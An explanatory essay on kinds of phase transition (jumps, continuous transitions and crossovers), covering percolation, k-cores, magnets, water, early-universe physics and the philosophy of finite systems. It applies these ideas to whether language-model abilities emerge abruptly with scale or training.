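Riordan and Warnke (2011), in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, called the physicists' conclusion correct but their argument "very far from a mathematical proof". The argument concerned only one rule, which was not the product rule, and in Riordan and Warnke's reading it assumed that the transition is continuous. They supplied their own proof.

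Their theorem covers every rule that draws a fixed number ℓ of random nodes at each step and, if those nodes all lie in different clusters, adds at least one link between them. The product rule is one such rule, with ℓ = 4. For any rule of this kind on n nodes, the probability that the largest cluster grows from a negligible fraction of the nodes to a fixed fraction δ within a negligible fraction of n steps goes to zero as n grows.

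The proof supposes that a jump occurs and examines the network about δn/(ℓ²k) steps earlier, for some cluster size k. That is too few steps to collect δn nodes from clusters smaller than k, so at least δn/2 nodes must already be in clusters of size k or more. But most of these nodes cannot be in clusters far larger than k. Whenever the ℓ random nodes all fall into different large clusters, the rule has to merge two of those clusters. If the clusters were very large, there would be few of them, and these forced mergers would produce a giant cluster before the supposed jump.

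A fixed share of the nodes must therefore lie in clusters of between k and Bk nodes, where B is a constant. In the short time left before the jump, the rule has little chance of drawing a node from any particular cluster of that size, so many of these clusters survive. Suppose the surviving clusters contain 1% of all nodes when the jump comes. The same reasoning holds for k = 1, B, B² and so on, so each of these size ranges must contain at least 1% of the nodes. Together, 101 ranges would contain at least 101% of the nodes, which is impossible.

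The theorem rules out a jump but only weakly limits how steep the curve can be. The growth to a fraction δ must take at least some fixed fraction of n steps, but that fraction shrinks roughly as the inverse of a double exponential as δ becomes small. Riordan and Warnke also left open whether the product rule's curve converges to a single limit as n grows.

The transition is continuous in the infinite limit, but a large part of a practical-sized network that grows by the product rule would still connect at once. D'Souza and Nagler, one of whom co-wrote the 2009 paper, describe the early evidence as "strong, yet ultimately misleading", and recommend measuring the largest increase in S that a single link causes. For the product rule, this increase shrinks as n^(−0.065). Making the network a thousand times larger therefore reduces it by only about a third, and making it ten times smaller would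 require about 10¹⁵ times as many nodes.

Small changes to the rules can produce true jumps. Riordan and Warnke note in their companion paper in *Science* that a jump becomes possible if the number of nodes the rule draws can grow with the network. According to D'Souza and Nagler, growth as slow as log(log n) is enough. For a billion nodes log(log n) is about 3, and for 10¹⁸ nodes it is still below 4, so no simulation could distinguish such a rule from one that draws a fixed number of nodes. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011) proved in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes* that the transition is discontinuous for a class of processes in which each link joins a node drawn from the whole network to one drawn from a restricted set.

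A continuous start does not exclude later jumps either. D'Souza and Nagler describe a rule that draws three nodes and favors merging clusters of similar size. Its giant cluster emerges continuously, but after the threshold it grows through infinitely many real jumps, some arbitrarily close to the threshold. The positions of these jumps differ between runs, even in an infinite network.

### The 3-core, which does jump

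Random linking with no selection rule also produces a jump if one measures the network's 3-core instead of its largest cluster. The 3-core is the largest part of the network in which every node has at least three links to other nodes in that part. It is what remains after repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than three links until none are left. In *Sudden Emergence of a Giant k-Core in a Random Graph*, Pittel, Spencer and Wormald found that a large random network has no 3-core below an average of about 3.35 links per node, but above that has one containing at least about 27% of the nodes.

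A short calculation shows where the jump comes from. Let q be the chance that a link leads to a node that survives the deletion. In a large random network with c links per node on average, the number of surviving neighbours of a node then follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ = cq. A node at the end of a link survives if it has at least two other surviving neighbours, so

q = 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ), and therefore c = μ / [1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ)].

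This formula gives the average number of links per node needed to sustain a core with a given μ. It is 5.5 for μ = 0.5, 3.8 for μ = 1, 3.35 for μ = 1.79 and 3.7 for μ = 3. The minimum is at μ = 1.79, so with an average of fewer than 3.35 links per node, the only solution is no core. At the minimum, the chance that a node has three or more surviving neighbours is 0.27, which is the fraction of nodes in the core when it first appears. Janson and Luczak (2008) state the general form of this result in *Asymptotic normality of the k-core in random graphs*.

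A small core cannot exist because each node needs several neighbours in the core to stay in it. When q is small, the chance of having two surviving neighbours is about (cq)²/2, which is much less than q, so a small core would keep losing nodes until none were left. A node in the ordinary giant cluster needs only one surviving neighbour. The chance of having one is about cq, which is greater than q when c exceeds 1, so the cluster can grow from zero size.

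This jump does not shrink as the network grows. Janson and Luczak add random links one by one to a network that starts with none, and show that a single link takes the 3-core from nothing to very nearly 27% of the nodes. Chance affects only when the core appears. For a million nodes, this happens after about 1.68 million links, with a typical variation of fewer than 900.

The 3-core also keeps one feature of continuous transitions. Its growth after the jump is proportional to the square root of the distance past the threshold. The formula puts 27% of the nodes in the 3-core at 3.35 links per node, 31% at 3.36 and 37% at 3.40. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) therefore classes the transition as hybrid, unlike the product rule's, which only looked hybrid, because it has the jump of a first-order transition and the singularity of a continuous one.

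A hybrid transition can show warning signs when approached from one side but not the other. Goltsev, Dorogovtsev and Mendes, in *k-core (bootstrap) percolation on complex networks*, trace its critical behaviour to the nodes that have exactly the minimum number of links within the core. If one of these nodes loses a neighbour in the core, it drops out, and others like it may then drop out too. As a network loses links and approaches the threshold from above, connected groups of these nodes grow, and removing one node can make a vast region of the core collapse. When a network gains links and approaches the threshold from below, this warning sign is absent because there is no core yet.

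Averaging over samples can hide the jump. *Equivalent-neighbor k-core percolation in two dimensions* (2026) first simulates many samples of networks near the threshold, where any two nodes may be linked. Only some samples have a core, and the average over all samples rises smoothly even though no single sample does. The jump reappears when the average includes only the samples with a core.

Whether a growing random network jumps therefore depends on which part of it is measured. The 2-core, which is what remains after repeatedly deleting nodes with fewer than two links, appears together with the giant cluster at one link per node. *Introduction to graphs* notes that the 2-core's size starts with zero slope. At 1.1 links per node, the giant cluster contains about 18% of the nodes and the 2-core less than 2%. The 3-core does not appear until that average has tripled.

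## Crossovers, where change is rapid and nothing is singular

With an applied field h and u = 1, Landau's equilibrium condition for a magnet is

rm + m³ = h, or r = h/m − m².

With a positive field, m is never zero, even above the critical temperature. It is small when the magnet is hot and grows as r falls. At r = 0 it equals h^(1/3), which is 0.215 for h = 0.01 and 0.1 for h = 0.001.

The second form of the equation shows that the zero-field curve's singular point is gone. As m increases from zero, h/m and −m² both fall, so r falls too and never levels off. Each r therefore has exactly one positive m. The change is a crossover because the curve is smooth over the whole range, with the finite slope −1/(h/m² + 2m).

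A crossover can still be steep. The greatest absolute slope of m against r is 1.5 for h = 0.01, 3.3 for h = 0.001 and 33 for h = 0.000001. It becomes infinite only at h = 0. On a graph with widely spaced points, a crossover in a very weak field looks the same as a continuous transition.

### Why a crossover has no exact location

At the continuous transition, the magnetization, the specific heat and the susceptibility are all singular at r = 0. A crossover has no singular point, so its location depends on which feature of which curve we choose to define it. In the magnet with a field h, m rises most steeply at r = 0. The susceptibility, 1/(r + 3m²), peaks at r = 3(h/4)^(2/3). The specific heat, which would jump at r = 0 without a field, is halfway through its rise at r = (h/2)^(2/3).

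| Field h | r where m rises most steeply | r where the specific heat is halfway up | r where the susceptibility peaks | Height of that peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.055 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.0063 | 0.012 | 42 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.00012 | 4,200 |

None of the three midpoints is more correct than the others. They move closer together as the field weakens and meet only when it is zero. In a finite system, even a true transition has slightly different midpoints for different quantities, but these converge as the system grows. If they stay apart in ever larger systems, the change is a crossover.

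Crossovers can also produce false warnings. The recovery time after a small disturbance still equals the susceptibility, so for h = 0.01 recovery slows but never takes more than about 9 time units. Extrapolating a straight line through the recovery rates at r = 0.2 and r = 0.1 correctly located the continuous transition, but here it gives a transition near r = −0.05, where there is none.

### Two routes from water to steam

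Water shows all three kinds of change, depending on the pressure. Below the critical pressure of 22 megapascals (MPa), heating makes it boil, and its density jumps. At exactly the critical pressure, the transition is continuous, and the density falls infinitely steeply at 374 °C but doesn't jump. At higher pressures there is only a crossover. At 25 MPa, the density falls from about 510 kg per cubic metre at 375 °C to about 170 at 400 °C, with no bubbles and no latent heat. Engineers often use the temperature at which the specific heat peaks, near 385 °C at this pressure, as a substitute for the boiling point.

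The same water can therefore turn into the same steam with or without a jump. Suppose it starts as liquid at 90 °C and ends as steam at 110 °C, both at atmospheric pressure. If it is heated at that pressure, its density jumps at 100 °C. Menon and Callender's *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes* describes another route, which goes around the critical point. One can compress the liquid to 25 MPa, heat it to 400 °C, let the pressure fall back to atmospheric at that temperature, and cool the steam to 110 °C. The density falls more than 1,600-fold on either route, but on the second it passes through every value in between.

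The size of the total change is therefore not evidence of a jump. Under the definitions used here, a path into the region beyond the critical point is a continuous phase transition only if it goes through the critical point itself, although Menon and Callender use the term for the passage into that region.

This detour exists because no quantity is exactly zero in the liquid and non-zero in the gas. If there were one, every route between them would contain a non-analytic point, since an analytic function that is zero over a whole range is zero everywhere. In a magnet with no applied field, the magnetization is such a quantity, zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. Applying a field makes it non-zero in both, which opens a detour.

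### Two cases from the early universe

As the universe cooled after the Big Bang, it went through two changes, and physicists could determine what kind each was only by calculation. They simulated the relevant theories on grids. A simulated box is finite, so all its curves are smooth, and physicists have to look at how the curves change as the box grows.

The usual way to tell a crossover from a phase transition is to measure how the peak of a susceptibility changes with the system's volume V. The susceptibility equals V times the variance of the order parameter's average over the system. At a first-order transition, the whole system fluctuates between two phases. If their order parameters differ by Δ, the variance is about Δ²/4 at any volume, so the peak grows in proportion to V. In a crossover, a large system consists of many regions that fluctuate independently, so the variance falls as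 1/V and the peak stops growing. At a continuous transition, the correlated regions grow with the system, and the peak usually grows as V raised to a power less than one.

The earlier of the two changes was the electroweak transition, in which the Higgs field gave elementary particles their masses. In 1996 nobody knew the mass of the Higgs boson. Approximate calculations gave a first-order transition for a light Higgs, but they failed for masses above about 80 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Particle physicists use this unit of energy for both masses and temperatures. *Is There a Hot Electroweak Phase Transition at m_H ≳ m_W?* (Kajantie, Laine and colleagues, 1996) reported simulations for heavier masses as well.

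For a Higgs mass of 120 GeV, the susceptibility had a strong peak at a temperature of about 213 GeV, which suggested a phase transition. But on grids from 12 to 64 sites on a side, a 150-fold range of volumes, the height of the peak stayed finite, as in a crossover. For a Higgs mass of 60 GeV, the height grew in proportion to the volume. Kajantie and colleagues concluded that the line of first-order transitions ends at a Higgs mass between 70 and 95 GeV, probably near 80. Above the endpoint, they write, the system behaves "much like water above the critical point". They could not tell whether 80 GeV is above or below the endpoint, because ever larger volumes are needed close to it to see whether the peak stays finite.

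The result mattered for a proposed explanation of why the universe contains more matter than antimatter. The explanation requires particles to be out of thermal equilibrium for a time. A first-order transition provides this, because bubbles of the new phase form and their walls sweep through the old one. A crossover has no bubbles, and the universe cooled so slowly that its particles stayed close to equilibrium. *Electroweak Phase Transition in the Early Universe?* (1996), which puts the endpoint near 70 GeV, concludes that the standard model of particle physics cannot produce the excess of matter in this transition.

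The Higgs boson, which physicists discovered in 2012, has a mass of about 125 GeV, well above either estimate of the endpoint. The standard model therefore predicts a crossover without bubbles, although theories with additional particles may still have a first-order transition with them. Whether bubbles form depends on the kind of change, even though the universe would have ended up in much the same cold phase either way.

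The second change came when the universe had cooled to about two trillion kelvin, and free quarks combined into protons, neutrons and other particles. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2006) examined it with the same test in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*. The masses of the light quarks act much as the field does in a magnet, so using convenient but unrealistic masses can change the kind of transition. With three kinds of quark, for instance, the transition is first-order if the quarks have no mass, most probably a crossover for intermediate masses, and first-order again for infinite masses.

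Putting the theory on a grid can also introduce errors. In simplified simulations with three equally heavy quarks, one grid method gave a first-order transition whenever the pion, a light particle made of quarks, had a mass below about 300 megaelectronvolts (MeV). Another method with the same grid spacing put the limit at about 70 MeV. The real pion's mass is about 140 MeV, so the two methods disagreed about the kind of transition at that mass.

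Aoki and colleagues therefore used realistic quark masses and repeated the calculation at four grid spacings so they could extrapolate to zero spacing. On the coarser grids, their largest box had eight times the volume of the smallest, so a first-order transition would have made the peak eight times higher. They saw no dependence on volume. After they extrapolated to zero spacing, the peak still did not grow as it would at a true transition, although the volume changed by a factor of five. They also extrapolated the inverse of the peak's height to infinite volume. A true transition would give zero, but their result was 11 standard errors away from it.

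A strong first-order transition would have let the quark matter supercool before bubbles formed. Colliding bubbles could have produced gravitational waves, and dense nuggets left between them might have contributed to dark matter. The crossover rules out these scenarios and, according to Aoki and colleagues, makes traces of the change hard to find by astronomical observation.

### Whether finite systems have phase transitions

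Kettles and magnets are finite too, so by the strict definition every change in them is a crossover. Physicists were slow to accept that exact transitions need infinite systems. Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011, *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*).

In 2001 the philosopher Craig Callender set out the problem as four statements that cannot all be true:

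1. Real systems have finitely many particles.
2. Real systems undergo phase transitions.
3. A phase transition occurs when the partition function, the sum Z that determines the free energy, has a singularity.
4. Statistical mechanics describes phase transitions.

Some writers reject the fourth statement and conclude that phase transitions are emergent, meaning that the theory of a system's particles cannot account for them. Callender rejects the third. He argues that there are good reasons to represent boiling as a singularity in thermodynamics, but that a theory of finitely many molecules does not have to reproduce that singularity literally.

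Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, replies that phase transitions are real physical discontinuities, like a drop breaking away from a tap. He argues that a faithful description therefore needs a curve with a real kink, which appears only in the infinite limit. "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear," he writes. Batterman allows that finite systems may approximate the singularity of a first-order transition, and bases his case mainly on critical points, where he thinks the notion of approximation fails.

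His premise is hard to establish by observation, because no thermometer can distinguish a true discontinuity in boiling water from a change spread over a temperature range too small to measure. Statistical mechanics predicts the second for finite systems.

Butterfield and Bouatta accept that exact singularities occur only in the limit of infinite system size, but hold that a weaker form of the same behaviour occurs in finite systems. They adopt Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a singularity. The definition can also require the system to be large enough, which would exclude four spins in a square. "Large enough" is vague, but they point out that "boil" is vague too.

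The philosopher James D. Fraser groups together Butterfield, John Norton, and Menon and Callender, all of whom explain the success of the infinite limit by features that infinite systems share with large finite ones. *Infinite Idealizations* (Norton, 2012) adds that people often mistake an approximation of a very large system for a claim about an infinite one. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) argues from how finite systems change with size that large ones contain "incipient singularities".

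Both sides can use the labels for finite systems, because each label describes what happens as the system grows. For example, a magnet of N spins below its Curie temperature has a magnetization per spin of either +0.9 or −0.9. If a field h changes the energy of a spin by ±h, the average magnetization is 0.9 tanh(0.9Nh/kT). With 100 spins, a field of about 0.016 kT brings this average to 90% of its full value. With 10²⁰ spins, a field 10¹⁸ times weaker is enough. Neither curve has a jump, but the range of fields over which the magnetization reverses shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so it makes sense to call the reversal first-order.

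At a continuous transition, the susceptibility peak grows more slowly than N. If N grows a million-fold, the peak grows about 180,000-fold in the two-dimensional Ising magnet and 1,000-fold in the mean-field magnet. In a crossover, the peak also grows at first, and stops only once the system is much larger than the correlation length. A steep curve measured at a single system size is therefore not enough to identify the kind of change.

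## Whether a jump in the order parameter is a jump in capability

To predict anything about capability from a transition, one has to specify the order parameter, the control parameter, and how the order parameter relates to what the system can do. People often leave out this last relationship, although it can create a jump in capability or remove one.

Suppose a magnetic latch holds a door shut once the magnetization m of its iron reaches 0.5. In the continuous transition with u = 1, m starts to rise at r = 0, but the latch first holds at r = −0.25, where the curve of m is smooth. In the weak first-order transition with b = 0.01 and c = 1, m jumps, but only to 0.087, which is too low for the latch to hold. It first holds at r = −0.06, after m has grown smoothly to 0.5. In both cases the door's behaviour changes abruptly where the iron has no transition.

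Writers on language models often treat a test score as both the order parameter and the capability, so they cannot examine whether a jump in one is a jump in the other. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which good performance comes with new, simplified representations inside the network, which a test score alone cannot establish. They also point out that emergence need not be abrupt.

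### What bends and what jumps

The free energy is continuous even at a first-order transition, because the two phases have the same free energy there. In Landau's example with b = c = 1, only its slope with respect to r jumps at the transition, from 0 to m²/2 = 0.375. So the quantity that a system minimises cannot jump in equilibrium, but any other property that differs between the two phases can.

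Training a model also minimises a quantity, the loss, which measures prediction error. Suppose a network can solve its task in two ways, and let x be the scale of training. Solution A has a loss of 1.0 − 0.1x and solution B a loss of 1.4 − 0.3x, and only B includes a certain skill.

| x | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lowest loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 | absent |
| 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | absent |
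| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | either |
| 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | present |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | present |

At x = 2 the lowest loss has no jump, and only its slope changes, from −0.1 to −0.3, while the skill appears all at once. Measurements below x = 2 show no sign of either change, because they all come from A. If A and B had the same skills, the switch from A to B would be just as abrupt but would not affect what the network can do.

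The table assumes that training always finds the better solution. If A instead persists until x = 3, as a metastable phase would, the loss itself drops from 0.70 to 0.50 when the network switches.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyses a real network of this kind, which compresses six input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Its solutions are regular polygons in which each corner represents one feature. The hexagon reconstructs all six features, but the pentagon has no corner for the sixth and always outputs zero for it.

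Chen and colleagues treat learning as Bayesian, which means that each setting of the network's weights has a probability that changes as training examples arrive. After n examples, the most probable solution is the one with the lowest free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ ln n + c,

where L is the loss, λ measures the solution's complexity and c is roughly constant. The pentagon has L = 0.0687 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has L = 0.0482 and λ = 8.5. The simpler pentagon therefore wins when examples are few. If c is the same for both, the hexagon takes over at about 445 examples. The lowest free energy bends there, while the loss of the most probable solution drops by 30%. The loss can jump in this case because Bayesian learning minimises F and not L alone.

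By the same formula, the odds shift from 10 to 1 in favour of the pentagon at about 306 examples to 10 to 1 in favour of the hexagon at about 576. Each solution either can rebuild the sixth feature or cannot, but the probability of getting one that can rises gradually as examples are added.

### A jump in a helium film

Whether a transition has a jump can also depend on which quantity one measures. In bulk liquid helium, the superfluid density, which measures how much of the liquid flows without friction, falls continuously to zero at the lambda point. In a very thin film, it drops to zero from a finite value. To measure it in a film, experimenters put the film on an oscillating surface, as Nelson describes in *Defects in Superfluids, Superconductors and Membranes*. Below the transition temperature, part of the helium stops moving with the surface, so the film seems too light, and the missing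 weight gives the superfluid density.

The drop, known as the Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, comes from vortices, tiny whirlpools in the film. A vortex costs energy, but it can sit in many places, which adds entropy. In a film of size R its free energy is approximately

F = (πρħ²/M² − 2kT) ln(R/a),

where ρ is the superfluid density, M the mass of a helium atom, ħ the reduced Planck constant and a the size of the vortex core. If the bracket is positive, free vortices are too costly to form in a large film. If it is negative, they multiply and destroy the frictionless flow. Superfluidity therefore cannot survive at temperature T with a density below 2kTM²/(πħ²). At 1 kelvin, this minimum is the mass of about five helium atoms per square nanometre. As the film warms, ρ falls gradually to the minimum and then drops to zero.

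Nelson stresses that the transition is still not first-order. The only singular part of the specific heat is a term proportional to exp(−C/√|T − T_c|), where C is a constant. This term and all its derivatives are zero at T_c, so the specific heat is infinitely smooth there even though it is not analytic. With C = 1, the exponential is 0.04 at a distance of 0.1 from T_c, 0.00005 at 0.01 and about 10⁻⁴⁴ at 0.0001. Nelson calls the singularity unobservable. The visible peak in the specific heat is rounded and lies above T_c.

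The usual order parameter, the average of the fluid's wave function, does not jump either, because in an infinite film it is zero both above and below the transition temperature. A device that depended on frictionless flow would fail at one exact temperature, even though someone measuring only the film's heat would miss the transition.

Finite size rounds off this jump too, as *Direct Evidence of the Discontinuous Character of the Kosterlitz-Thouless Jump* notes for simulations. *Observation of the universal jump across the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition* (2013) reports the same jump in thin layers of ultracold gas, where experimental limits rounded it into a smooth step.

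Language models provide a looser parallel. A study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of web articles on how these models work internally, found that models with more than one layer acquire most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text during a short stage of training. This stage appears in the overall loss only as a bump.

### Many small steps in one smooth curve

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as they grow, roughly as a power law, yet some of their abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for both. Its hypothesis is that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, or quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the share of predictions that use the k-th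 most frequently used quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a constant.

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it, the avoidable loss after a model has learned n quanta is proportional to the sum of the shares of the quanta it has not learned. That sum is roughly proportional to n^−α, a smooth power law. With α = 0.4 and 100 quanta already learned, the next one gives the model a skill it lacked but removes only about 0.4% of the avoidable loss. If each quantum needs the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the avoidable loss is also a power law in model size.

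Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The subtasks differed in frequency, as the theory requires. For each subtask, networks below approximately a certain size failed and larger ones succeeded, while the average loss followed a power law.

Real language models fit the theory less neatly. In the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens (words or pieces of words) dropped at one particular model size, while the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that several quanta help predict each token in the larger group, but concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also warn that some of the sharp drops could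 be noise, which repeated training runs at each size would help detect.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. It fits an S-shaped curve to the loss of each token and finds that most of the token's improvement falls within a limited stretch. The distribution of these stretches reproduces the smooth decline in total loss, whether plotted against training steps, amount of data or model size. In three runs with different random seeds, the example tokens improved at similar times, which makes noise a less likely explanation for steps during training. But an S-shaped curve is itself smooth, and fitting one to each token assumes a single main step, so the results are good evidence that learning is concentrated but do not show that it jumps.

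Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, reach a similar conclusion by grouping examples whose loss changes in the same way during training. They argue that breakthroughs happen often but a single loss figure hides them. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain how a new model design could improve the loss smoothly even though its theoretical advantage on certain artificial tasks is all-or-nothing.

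A model's loss is spread over thousands of skills, so a smooth loss curve is weak evidence against sudden new skills. One sudden skill is also weak evidence of a jump in overall capability, because the model's usefulness will rise smoothly if it is spread over skills in the same way.

### Tasks that need every part

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent contributions that add up. Many tasks need several skills at once, or many correct steps in a row, and the success rates of those skills or steps multiply.

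*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works out the simplest case. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot correct mistakes, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The longest task it can complete half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 100-step task | Task length with 50% success |
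|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

As accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99.9%, the success rate on the 100-step task rises from almost zero to 90%. For any fixed number of steps, p^t is a smooth function of p, so the change is a crossover under the definitions used here. It can still matter as much to a user as a jump would. A scoring rule that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can produce the same kind of steep rise.

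Sinha and colleagues then tested the assumption of constant accuracy. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then sent one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but among those that answered without reasoning first, even the best had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy per turn declined, partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on recent models that reason before answering. The formula therefore gives the general shape of the curve, but the accuracy of a single step may not predict where a particular model will start to fail.

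The same multiplication can make an ability rise steeply during training. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a composite ability needs n basic ones, and the model has a probability p of learning each basic one per unit of time. The probability that it has learned all n by time t is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p = 0.05, the probability that it has learned a given basic ability rises from 64% at t = 20 to 92% at t = 50. Over the same period, the probability that it has learned all the basic abilities in a composite of ten rises from 1% to 45%.

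But a model need not become able to combine skills in groups of every size at once. In the mathematical framework of *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), a model that is ten times larger does as well on pairs of skills as the original did on single skills. Another tenfold increase gives the same performance on groups of four. These are lower bounds on improvement, so real progress could be faster.

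### Model size as the control parameter

Krakauer and colleagues list the number of components, along with temperature, as a possible control variable. Varying the number of components is legitimate. But when size is the control variable, as it is on a graph of ability against model size, it cannot also be the quantity that goes to infinity to make a transition exact.

A magnet shows how such a graph can mislead. Suppose a physicist keeps the temperature below the Curie point, applies a constant field of h = 0.016 kT and varies only the number of spins N. The formula for a finite magnet, 0.9 tanh(0.9Nh/kT), gives an average magnetization of 14% of its full value with 10 spins, 41% with 30, 89% with 100 and almost 100% with 300. The physicist has not crossed a phase transition, because neither the temperature nor the field has changed, even though the results look like an ability that small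 magnets lack and large ones have.

The threshold in this graph depends on the field. If the field is ten times weaker, the same rise happens between 100 and 3,000 spins. On a logarithmic axis, the curve moves to the right but doesn't get steeper, however large the magnets are.

The quantization model has exact thresholds in model size because it assumes that quanta are all-or-nothing, not because many components act together. If each quantum needs C parameters, the k-th one appears at a size of kC.

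To find out whether a real threshold is a phase transition, researchers need to increase a second quantity besides model size, such as the number of digits in a sum. For each number of digits, they could plot accuracy against model size divided by the size at which accuracy reaches 50%. If the curve keeps getting steeper as the sums get longer, the rise in accuracy may become a true jump in the limit of infinitely long sums. If the width of the rise settles at a fixed value, the change is a crossover rather than a phase transition.

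### One system's training and the next system

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, writes in a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* that she does not see why a jump during one system's training would be important unless it makes the finished system discontinuously better than its predecessor. By a discontinuity, she usually means that one system does much better than the one before it.

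The abruptness of a change within one network's training, such as grokking, does not show how much successive systems will differ. Suppose a model's score on some skill rises from 0% to 80% within an hour of training. For users, the improvement is two percentage points if the previous model scored 78%, and 60 points if it scored 20%. The improvement would be the same if the new model had learned the skill gradually.

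In the two-solution example also, if x is the number of training steps, every finished system may have passed x = 2 long before its release, so users would never see the skill appear. They see the jump only if x differs between finished systems, as size does, and one release lies below x = 2 and the next above it. A system that keeps learning while in use is an exception, because a jump in its training changes a system that people already rely on.

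Comparing systems also requires a scale. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (first published in 2018) measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In computer chess, a jump in 2007 equaled a little over five years of progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology, and AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps.

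These figures exclude cases in which a measure first rises from zero. By this method, the first scooter of a new brand would count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters of that brand. The same is true of a skill that one model lacks and the next one has, and of any order parameter that is zero in one phase. AI Impacts argues that if such a novelty is important, some older and broader measure should jump too, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

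Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose view appears in the same post as Grace's reply, expects larger differences between systems than AI Impacts does. He expects new designs to improve much faster than old ones from the moment they start learning, and does not think leaps within one system's learning are the central issue. He gives the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example. Nobody claims its learning curve had massive discontinuities, he says, but its developers had rebuilt the earlier AlphaGo rather than just training it longer.

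## Abilities that appear as models are scaled up

Wei and colleagues based their 2022 case for emergent abilities mostly on results others had published. They plotted test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each point represents a separate model, and the main graphs cover eight tests and five families of models. In these tests, the prompt contains a few solved examples and then a new question.

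One test combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it up to 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models up to 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some prompting techniques follow the same pattern. For instance, asking a model to write out intermediate steps began to help only at around 100 billion parameters.

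Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Their best historical example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without a significant change in design.

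"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" does not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold, and its table suggests otherwise. Performance on versions of MMLU first rose above chance at 175 billion parameters in GPT-3, 280 billion in Gopher and 70 billion in Chinchilla. These sizes differ fourfold, but the models' training compute differs by less than a factor of two. The threshold therefore depends on whether the control parameter is model size or training compute.

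### Three points on an addition test

Three-digit addition has become a standard example. Accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, according to figures that Krakauer and colleagues take from Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The rise from 8% to 80% spans a 13-fold increase in size with no model in between, so these figures can't show whether accuracy jumped or climbed gradually.

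A jump, a continuous transition and a crossover can all fit these figures. In the table below, the jump happens at 50 billion parameters. The continuous transition begins at the same size, and accuracy then rises as the eighth root of the distance past that point, like the magnetization in the two-dimensional Ising model. The crossover follows the smooth formula exp[−2.53 (13/N)^0.93], where N is the number of parameters in billions.

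| Parameters (billions) | Jump | Continuous transition | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 13 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 25 | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| 49 | 8% | 8% | 48% |
| 51 | 80% | 47% | 49% |
| 100 | 80% | 72% | 68% |
| 175 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The curves differ by up to 40 percentage points, but only at model sizes with no data. Testing models with 25 and 49 billion parameters would distinguish the crossover from the other two curves. Distinguishing the jump from the continuous transition would require models very close to 50 billion parameters, and an even steeper continuous curve could still look like a jump.

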